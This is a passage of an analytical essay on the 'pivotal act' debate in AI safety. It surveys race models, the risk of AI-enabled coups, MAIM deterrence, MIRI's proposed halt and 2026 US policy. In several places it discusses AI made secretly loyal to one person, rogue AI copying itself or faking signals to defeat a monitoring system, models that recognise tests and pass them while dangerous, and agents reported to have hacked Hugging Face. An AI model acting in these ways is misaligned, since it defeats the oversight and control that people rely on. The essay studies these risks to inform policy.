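Even a developer that had stopped all its rivals and kept its system might have less time than it expected. Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) explains why. He makes very generous assumptions. A group of people who have been enhancing their own intelligence builds a limited AI, which uploads them and permanently removes any threat from outside projects. The limited AI keeps everyone calm and sane, and lets them launch a far more powerful, world-reshaping AI if a majority votes for it. A majority can also take the vote away from members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

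As a precaution, the group has tried each new enhancement on only a quarter of its members. After the upload, the most recently enhanced members realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they will probably exclude the changed members from every later decision. The changed members therefore want to launch the powerful AI soon, while they can still influence the details. They are the cleverest and probably the most persuasive people in the group, and they can truthfully warn the others that enhancement is dangerous and that waiting has risks.

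The powerful AI's goal might have a flaw that nobody has found. Cederborg's example comes from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. One published version, Parliamentarian CEV, turned out to give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. Nobody noticed this for many years, although the proposal was fairly well known. Cederborg argues that people who are good at making an AI pursue a goal may not be good at seeing what is wrong with the goal.

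Such a detailed story is unlikely to come true, and Cederborg acknowledges that each added detail makes it less likely. But he argues that anyone who thinks these questions can wait until after a pivotal act has to rule out every story of this kind. In a more ordinary story he adds, the public controls the limited AI and a launch needs a two-thirds majority in a referendum. If 70% of voters favour a particular goal and their share falls by one percentage point a year, they have a little over three years before they lose the power to launch. They may prefer an imperfect AI now to somebody else's AI later. Bostrom's argument about ordinary deaths would add to the pressure to launch early.

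### Who would hold the power after a full success

Soares accepts that a small group should not decide humanity's future. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he argues that some small group will probably have to carry out a pivotal act anyway, because no competent worldwide collaboration is in charge of AI. Like MIRI in 2017, he wants lasting decisions to wait until the acute risk period is over. He thinks the group should then hand the question of what comes next to a process that allows moral progress, and he illustrates why by asking readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place 2,000 years ago.

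He is fairly optimistic about the hand-over, because science has a good record on difficult problems and people would no longer have to hurry. He also thinks anyone able to end the acute risk period without killing everyone must be unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to want to give the power away. He takes it as a good sign that, as far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers were trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future.

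Those researchers might not be the people in charge. Executives run the leading companies, governments can override them, and Yudkowsky doubted that either would deliberately cooperate with a pivotal act. A group that had carried one out would also have shown that it was willing to override everyone else when it thought the stakes were high enough, and it might do so again if the hand-over seemed to be heading for a bad result.

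One critic told Soares that no hand-over process is neutral. Somebody has to decide whose views count, how to resolve disagreements and what it means for a person's values to improve, and each choice favours some values over others. The critic didn't mind this but thought Soares should say so openly. A defender answered that people would probably agree on the important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and could live differently where their tastes differed. The defender may be right, but the developer still has to choose the process before it starts.

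Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that AI could make coups easier. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but a leader whose AI could do all those jobs would need nobody's consent. The study describes three ways this could happen: AI workers that openly obey one person, AI systems that are secretly loyal to somebody, and a few people having sole access to the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design. Stopping all other projects would give the developer that sole access. The study also lists sabotaging rivals as one way a leading project could extend a temporary advantage.

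In one of their scenarios, Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and does not at first want to rule. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the project's technology into weapons, so he has his AI make all its successors secretly loyal to him. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state. At each step he takes control because he thinks others will misuse it, and the reasoning for a pivotal act is similar.

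Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a single project could reduce racing and spend more on safety, but they want several comparable projects, partly so that the AI from one can monitor the AI from another. A fully successful pivotal act would leave no other project to do this. They also warn that a successful coup in the country with the best AI might lead to control of the rest of the world, and that the coup's leaders might stay in power indefinitely.

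### Whether a developer could give the power up

If a developer gave up its power by deleting the system, rivals would start to rebuild because nobody would be stopping them. To keep the acute risk period from returning, the developer would have to hand the system to someone else, perhaps an international body, and persuade the world that it had given up control.

A developer that carried out a pivotal act would find it hard to prove that it had later given up control of its AI. A trained model is a file, so the developer could keep a copy, and its staff would still know how to train another. Even if it handed over the only copy, the system might be secretly loyal to its makers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that independent auditors would need the training data, the code and access to the model's internal workings to look for such loyalties. They also expect that if one project were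 far ahead of the rest, only its own people would have the expertise to search for them. A successful pivotal act would probably put one project that far ahead.

The recommended safeguards are easier to set up before anyone has the power. Important orders could require several people's approval, and auditors could store a digital fingerprint of the model in several places so that anyone could later check that nobody had altered the model. Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they expect that some potential coup leaders would act only if an easy opportunity arose, so removing such opportunities would still help.

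A developer could try to build the hand-over into the system, much as Cederborg's limited AI answers to a majority vote. Once it had stopped the other projects, the system would refuse its makers' orders and take instructions from a body such as a council of thirty governments. The world would have good reason to believe this only if outsiders had examined the system beforehand. But those outsiders would learn its purpose, and some would feel obliged to warn the projects it was about to attack. If the developer kept the plan secret, other governments would learn of the council only after the attack, from the company that had disabled their computers.

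## How the plan affects rivals before anyone carries it out

A developer that hid its system's purpose from outsiders would have to keep the secret the whole time it was hiring people and building the system. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch argues that an organisation planning a pivotal act does harm during that time, even if it never carries out the act.

### Distrust, suspicion and haste

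A company planning a pivotal act needs staff who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects that they will struggle to collaborate in good faith and that other institutions will stop wanting to work with them. This could make AI development less safe. For example, if the company found a dangerous flaw in a common training method, it ought to warn its competitors, but they might see the warning as an attempt to slow them down.

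He expects trust to weaken inside the company too. As the company grows, colleagues know each other less well, and some leave for other employers. A recruit who questions the plan may look like somebody about to expose it. Staff who fear that suspicion are less likely to say that the system isn't ready, which is the warning the company most needs. Once the company has a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the company down or prepare a defence. In the example of the four-month lead, the safety team would be asking people who had joined the company in order to act to accept a year of checks.

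Competitors may learn from staff who change jobs that the company is willing to destroy their equipment. Critch points out that people there may fear for their safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure them. They also stand to lose any say over the future and any chance to try their own ideas about alignment. He expects this to make them more desperate, so they race harder and take more risks.

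Joking about pivotal acts could have some of the same effect. Critch had often heard people say that some laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed them, they explained that they didn't really mean it, though at least a dozen others did. He wanted to discourage the joke because people who take it seriously may panic.

His list is a forecast, and he gives no example of an organisation that suffered these effects. Armies and intelligence services keep hostile projects going for decades without falling apart. Unlike a company planning to attack its competitors, though, they can prosecute people who leak and point to a government that authorised the work.

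### The replies to Critch

One commenter accepted that the plan would cause problems but objected that Critch never compared it with the alternatives. The commenter thought that aiming for an act by one developer would reduce the chance of extinction more than aiming for a joint act by many governments, because one developer acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that the commenter was still ignoring what leads up to the act, because nobody can build an organisation capable of it without first frightening other laboratories and institutions.

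The commenter is right that the alternatives matter, but gave no basis for the "orders of magnitude" figure. A higher chance of success also doesn't settle the comparison, because the plan could make catastrophe more likely whenever it fails.

Another commenter rejected Critch's claim that supporters of pivotal acts were committing a fallacy, and said they were simply more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act. The commenter argued that telling them this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. The commenter agreed with Critch that calling for aggressive action does harm, and thought that urging it on laboratories one can't influence might be both harmful and unlikely to achieve anything.

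The pessimists' main evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and sometimes more dangerous abilities. Governments had seen frightening demonstrations and had plenty of proposals for regulation, yet the world had not banned the research. One commenter added that a ban should be easier there than in AI, since everybody understands plagues and no giant industry depends on the experiments. Others replied that governments might take AI more seriously if shown that it could overthrow a government, though neither side could point to a close precedent.

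A different commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler whom the whole world obeyed would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch's objection fits this picture well, because a company that plans an attack uses up political support years before it knows whether its technology will be good enough to do without it.

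In the comments, a critic compared the pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. A supporter thought a better comparison was a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses, and said people should obviously release it. Perhaps they should, but if a laboratory's neighbours learned that it was secretly preparing any self-spreading virus, they would be alarmed long before the release, and they could not know which kind it was.

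### A race in which precautions cost speed

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a way to work out what such alarm might do. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster.

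Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win and succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so holding back is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two choices are equally good when

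*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to

*s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more care than that, the follower would gain by overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance is 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

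A plan to shut down the loser raises enmity. A company that expects second place to mean a smaller share of the market might have an enmity of 0.5. If it learns that the winner intends to wreck its computers, its enmity will be closer to 1. It will then accept more risk to avoid losing, and the leader has to drop some precautions to stay in front. In this model, a leader that frightens its rival ends up with a more dangerous system, even if its lead hasn't changed.

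The results are similar when averaged over all the leads that might arise. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so that the largest possible lead equals the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 then raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67% with two teams, and from 67% to 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. In their model, such hatred would do little further damage, because a follower with an enmity of 1 is already willing to give up every precaution. Real companies and states that hated each other that much could do harm in other ways.

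One defender of pivotal acts thought that good people had no need to race one another, because they should be equally happy for any of them to build the decisive AI. In the model, this is an enmity near 0, which would remove the danger. But each team would have to be confident that the others were both good and competent, and the people most willing to attack their competitors are likely to be those who think their competitors are neither.

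### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only vague information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and can't be sure how safe their precautions make them. They also adjust to one another over years, whereas the model covers only the final equilibrium. It leaves out theft, sabotage and agreements, and it assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although understanding a system better may also make it more useful.

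For pivotal acts, the model's most important omission is what happens after the first AI is built. In the model, the race ends at that point, so nobody can cause a disaster later by building an unsafe AI. The model therefore includes the plan's harm but not its benefit of preventing such disasters.

A rough way to add the benefit is to suppose that, after a safe first AI, somebody else causes a catastrophe with probability *d* unless a pivotal act is carried out, which always prevents it. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of a good outcome is 0.6 × (1 − *d*) without the plan and 0.3 with the plan and the higher enmity it brings. The plan is therefore better only if *d* is above 50%. This shows how people can agree about the harm and disagree about the plan. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the later danger could accept everything Critch says about racing and still favour the plan, while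 someone who puts the later danger at 20% should reject it. The 50% threshold depends on the made-up enmities.

### When the rival is a state

A company that fears a competitor can race harder or call the police, but a state can also attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state building a highly capable AI endangers everyone if it loses control of the AI and can threaten other states' survival if it keeps control. Other states therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. If all states expect this, none will dare to bid for dominance. The writers call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it could be stable if states take care to maintain it.

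A pivotal act is a bid for dominance in this sense, whatever the motive. A foreign government that learned of the plan would have a reason to attack before the system was finished, and even the most careful developer could be its first target. The attacker might not care whether the developer was acting for its home government.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that states would go so far. Superintelligence remains theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. They cite a working paper on preventive attack from RAND, an American think tank, for this last point. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war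 in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A known plan to disable everyone else's projects would also make AI work look less harmless.

Rivals may also lose sabotage as a moderate option. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A company preparing a pivotal act would protect itself against spies and hackers as well as it could, leaving a frightened government with fewer ways to stop it short of bombing.

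Three RAND researchers assessed MAIM and its implications for policy in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and two of them have also proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the US AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines helped then because a country that could survive an attack and strike back had less need to strike first. Similarly, a state that expects to cope with a rival reaching AGI first has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres.

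A pivotal act works against this kind of stability, which depends on rivals believing that their defences will hold. The developer needs a system that can defeat every rival's defences, so each improvement in their resilience makes its plan harder to carry out.

### Whether secrecy would help

Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* why a state would probably fail to avoid alarming its rivals by keeping the plan secret. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They show that the same assumptions make a race dangerous, because a state that believed its rival was about to gain such an advantage would have a reason to attack first, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited.

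They find three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the state would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide its progress, but rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.
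- Its rivals might believe that they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

Rivals who can keep up by stealing the project's work may turn to force if better security shuts their spies out. Extreme security also tends to put everything in one place, which makes the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

In one respect, a company could hide its plan more easily than a state could hide its project. Frontier developers already have huge data centres and secretive researchers, so the company's work would look much like an ordinary commercial project, including from orbit. A few executives could keep the system's intended use to themselves until the system was nearly ready. But if the company followed MIRI's advice to keep the system's abilities to a minimum, its engineers would have to know the task too.

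Hiding how capable a system is raises a separate question, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a surprising answer. With two teams and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, as before, the average chance of disaster is:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

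The first row is the safest, but a company can't avoid knowing its own capability. If it and its rival both keep their results secret, they are in the second row, which is no better than full openness and sometimes worse. A team that knows it is weak, but doesn't know how strong its rival is, drops its precautions to improve its chances.

This changes if ability matters much more than haste. With capabilities spread from 0 to 3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is about 15% when each team knows only its own capability, and about 30% when both teams know both capabilities. So secrecy about results might help when cutting corners gains little speed. But secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach, as Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge, and the suspicion it causes could raise enmity enough to cancel the benefit.

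### Whether a public promise would help

A developer could instead promise publicly never to attack its competitors. The case for such a promise is strongest if racing is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

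Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Now suppose the winner is known to be planning to disable the loser's projects, and each state scores that loss at −10 instead of 0. Holding back is then better only if *p* is above about 58%. The plan therefore raises the level of trust each state needs in the other, and it also makes that trust harder to justify.

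A promise would help if it restored some of that trust. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, although it would prefer that nobody did. A promise that lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10% would change its decision.

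*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states and shows that how much a promise helps depends on the situation. When both states prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, signals of intention can decide the outcome. When the two are nearly equal and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race regardless of promises. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard sees a chance to overtake, so a sincere promise of restraint from the leader could encourage the laggard to race.

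The smaller the winner's advantage, the less rivals need to fear catastrophe for pausing to be rational. A plan to shut down the loser pushes that advantage towards its maximum, which makes a pause harder to sustain. A believable promise not to shut down the loser would reduce the advantage, even without an agreement to slow down.

The promise is hard to make believable. Katzke and Futerman call a public statement a relatively weak commitment device, because a developer that breaks it loses little more than credibility and perhaps some social approval. Even that penalty might not deter a developer planning a pivotal act, since it expects to have disabled its competitors by the time they learn that it lied. It would still have good reason to make the promise, as cover. A strong commitment would have to change the payoffs enough that keeping it was the best choice whatever others did, and a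 company can hardly arrange that alone.

A promise not to attack competitors could still do some good inside the company. Recruits would join expecting the company to keep it, and anyone planning an attack in secret would have to hide it from all of them. An employee who discovered such a plan could cite the promise when reporting it to the police.

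## Whether many actors could do the job instead of one

An employee who reported a secret plan to the police would be relying on the state to restrain one company. Critch wants states and companies to restrain dangerous AI projects everywhere, which would make a pivotal act by one developer unnecessary. The fifth premise of the argument for pivotal acts is that nobody else will stop the unsafe projects in time. There was little evidence for or against this premise when Critch rejected it in 2022, but there is rather more now.

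### Critch's AI immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes the result people want from how they get it. His example of a result is the worldwide system of secure networks and electromagnetic-pulse emitters for shutting down rogue AI, which he calls an "AI immune system". If one company built it and imposed it on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. Critch would call it a pivotal process if several companies designed the emitters, governments installed them on their own territory, and network operators secured their own equipment.

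He thinks the process is safer because the world changes one piece at a time. If the emitters in Norway started wrecking hospital servers, Sweden could cancel its order. He also thinks it is easier, because its organisers wouldn't alarm everybody and wouldn't need a laboratory of people prepared to attack other companies. He says a chief executive who employed such people would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

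The claim that many actors could do the job more easily than one is less convincing. If ten governments each have a 90% chance of doing their part and the immune system needs all ten, it has about a 35% chance of working. A saboteur with a 90% chance of stopping each of ten rivals has the same chance of stopping them all. The organisers have an advantage over the saboteur because they can go back next year to a government that refuses this year. Critch doesn't predict that humanity will succeed, and he leaves open whether the immune system would be enough to end the danger.

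### Who should be able to destroy the hardware

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch says humanity should have weapons that can destroy computers ready for emergencies, for example when an AGI escapes its developers' control or a country builds one recklessly. He rejects the idea that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build them. Most people are glad that firefighters can break down doors, but they would worry about a furniture shop that trained its staff to break into other furniture shops.

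The distinction removes much of the harm that comes from planning. A company has less reason to cut its precautions if it expects a rival to win the race but not to wreck the company's computers afterwards. The weapons would still be dangerous, though. Destroying an unwilling country's data centres would be an attack on that country whether a company or an alliance did it, and a government could use the same weapons against its opponents at home.

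Handing the job to a government does not make it a job for many actors either. One participant in these debates argued that if an American agency used superhuman tools to shut down AI development, the act would still be unilateral, because it would surprise nearly everyone else with influence over the world. They expected the resulting distrust and conflict to raise the risk of extinction even if the act gained time. Critch's case therefore depends on the consent of the people affected, which a government can ignore as easily as a company can.

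### How much force the immune system would need

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor the world's computers, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who refused, and whether the world dictatorship running it all would stay friendly to its citizens. He also asked what Critch meant by making the internet "way more secure". If it meant having superhuman AIs rewrite the world's software so that nobody could hack it, the process would need much the same dangerous AI as a pivotal act.

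The example sounded less mild as other commenters filled in details. One, who knew a lot about computer hardware, thought a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs a conventional warhead, so the "emitters" would in effect be missiles. This commenter asked how often the system would fire by mistake, and what it would do if it were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

False alarms are a serious problem for any system that watches everything. A system that checks ten million servers a day and wrongly accuses one in a million would fire at innocent people ten times a day. Even with one mistake in a billion checks, it would do so about four times a year. Requiring human approval before each shot would help, but a rogue AI might need only minutes to copy itself elsewhere.

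The commenters also disagreed about whether a rogue AI could disable the system. The hardware expert said engineers can already build computers that are effectively impossible to hack, with code nobody can alter, several machines that vote on every decision, and very few outside connections. That might be enough to protect the mechanism that fires the pulse. The part that decides when to fire is harder to protect, because it must take in huge amounts of data from machines that a rogue AI may control, and somebody has to keep updating it. Another commenter thought a superhuman AI could stop the alarm from sounding, shield its computers, or fake the signal confirming that the emitters had fired. It might also look like an ordinary AI project until it was too strong to stop.

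Yudkowsky is right that the immune system would need worldwide monitoring and some force against countries that refused it. That makes the version with many actors frightening too, but it could still be much safer than giving the job to a superhuman system nobody has verified, so his point is not enough to defend the fifth premise. Nuclear inspections already rest on a similar combination of monitoring and threats. States that know the rules in advance can choose to comply, which they couldn't do if machines melted every GPU, and each state that joins leaves one fewer to coerce.

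### MIRI's call for a worldwide halt

Within a year, Yudkowsky was publicly arguing for a plan that needed many actors, and this time he said what force it would require. In March 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that governments should ban large AI training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for militaries. He wanted them to shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to bomb it. He had declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger.

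In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built by anyone, with anything like present methods, would kill people everywhere, so a halt has to cover every country. They suggest using the halt to enhance human intelligence, in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment.

In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in declared, monitored facilities. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so somebody who hid 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit.

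The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient algorithms. This is perhaps its most intrusive part, because inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as count chips. Without the ban, the limit on training would soon do little to hold back AI capabilities. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today.

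The drafters admit that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, cost industry and investors money, end America's technological lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also admit that it creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more, and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

The case for a halt keeps the first three premises of the original argument. An unaligned superhuman AI would still be catastrophic, one developer's safe AI would still not protect everyone, and other developers would still catch up, which is why the halt must be worldwide. The case rejects premise 4, because governments can find and close large data centres without a powerful AI, and premise 6, because MIRI thinks nobody can build a system trustworthy enough for a pivotal act. It treats premise 5 as something to change by campaigning.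 MIRI is no less worried about AI than before, but it has given up on having an AI company do the job.

One supporter of pivotal acts saw less of a break than this suggests, arguing that a moratorium that helped would itself be a pivotal act and that a pivotal act doesn't require one party to act alone. The supporter worried that a moratorium enforced with existing tools would end before researchers learned to align AI, so limited AIs might have to strengthen it with better computer security and tighter control of chips. This relies again on part of premise 4, but developers would have stopped racing and could take their time testing those AIs.

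### What outsiders had done by December 2026

Critch predicted in 2022 that companies would develop AI with surprising abilities before they reached AGI, and could show these abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. He expected those outsiders to then help with regulation. Pessimists replied that global institutions wouldn't act. Outsiders have since done a good deal, though most of it has no legal force.

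| Step in 2026 | What it involves | Who must comply now |
|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on new models, by July | Holding back or limiting releases | Anthropic and OpenAI had to |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Government orders to slow or shut down AI systems | Nobody; the bill is in committee |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | US support for tools to slow AI worldwide | Nobody |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | A permanent ban, and a pause until federal rules exist | Nobody; it is a bill |
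| US–China hotline and dialogue, September | Reporting incidents and further talks | The two governments, and only to talk |
| White House accord, 29 September | Company controls and outside audits | Nobody by law; six companies promised to |
| Amodei's outline, 30 November | Federal power to block unsafe models | Nobody; it is not yet a bill |

The restrictions in the first row are the best evidence against premise 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. So a government held back frontier AI while competition was intense. But it only limited who could use finished models, and a developer could carry out a pivotal act without releasing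 its model to customers.

An accident seems to have moved Congress. Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Danger brought outsiders in, as Critch expected, though no company had chosen to demonstrate the danger.

Many of the others calling for controls were insiders. By late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that progress could outrun people's ability to control AI, and that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes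 that it doesn't ask for a pause. One signer, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, hoped the letter would make the need for coordination common knowledge, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. It is encouraging that senior people at rival companies signed the same statement, since a race is most dangerous when competitors see each other's success as a disaster. Signing required little sacrifice, though. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

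### Shutdown powers and self-policing

The AI Kill Switch Act is the closest thing in Congress to Critch's Idea A. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, companies would have to keep the ability to disable their own systems, and the Homeland Security secretary could order them to use it. The secretary could issue an order if, for example, a system resisted shutdown, hid its actions from monitors, or caused at least ten deaths through unintended conduct. The response would have to be proportionate, and might start with cutting the system's computing power. The government would have no access to the companies' servers, so neither side could use the switch on the other's systems.

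This division of power is a sensible safeguard, but it works only on AI that a company still controls. If a system had copied itself onto other people's computers, the copies would keep running even if its maker promptly obeyed the order.

The bill also leaves out the situation that prompted it, the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test with an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders. A developer could likewise keep a system for a pivotal act outside the law by never offering it to outsiders.

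Some critics think the power would do more harm than good. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to use it quickly enough in an emergency. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first objection is a good reason to give officials better monitoring, though he draws the opposite conclusion.

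President Trump prefers to leave the job to the companies. Under the accord he signed with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the controls, hires an outside auditor and puts a board committee in charge of fixing problems. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him praising "tremendous self-policing". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing. The signers acknowledge that some of these steps might later become law.

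They also promised that their models won't hack other systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that deliberately hacked its rivals would be breaking the law, but arguably not that promise.

### Amodei's proposal and its opponents

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed much stronger measures, though he still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Mynavi News describes his five principles. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government-approved testers would examine models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would get access similar to that of employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more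 capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. Models that reached a given level of ability would have to meet the safety standards for that level.

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, a law like this would cover a system that a developer kept for itself. It would also slow recursive self-improvement, which might otherwise put one company far ahead. But the wait would not bind Chinese companies. If it delayed each generation of American models by its full length, a seven-month American lead would disappear within three or four generations. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could continue their research with older models during the wait.

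Several safety researchers quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said it would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't approve models one at a time when nobody knows how to tell which will turn out to be dangerous. Approval might then just give official permission for continued risk-taking. A regulator relying on behavioural tests would face the same problem that defeats a developer's own safety team, because a model that recognises a test can pass it and still be dangerous. Regulators could still refuse approval when the evidence is poor, whereas a developer afraid of its rivals might proceed anyway.

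Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, agreed with much of the essay but doubted Anthropic's sincerity. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says he will make passing his principles one of his top priorities, with federal law as a minimum that states can exceed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports both aims but worries that companies could game the required risk reports. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. MIRI's halt depends on the same condition, so the answer would show how far Amodei's position is from MIRI's.

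Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, take a position closer to MIRI's. Their bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. But it is an American bill, and under MIRI's argument other countries would have to obey the ban too.

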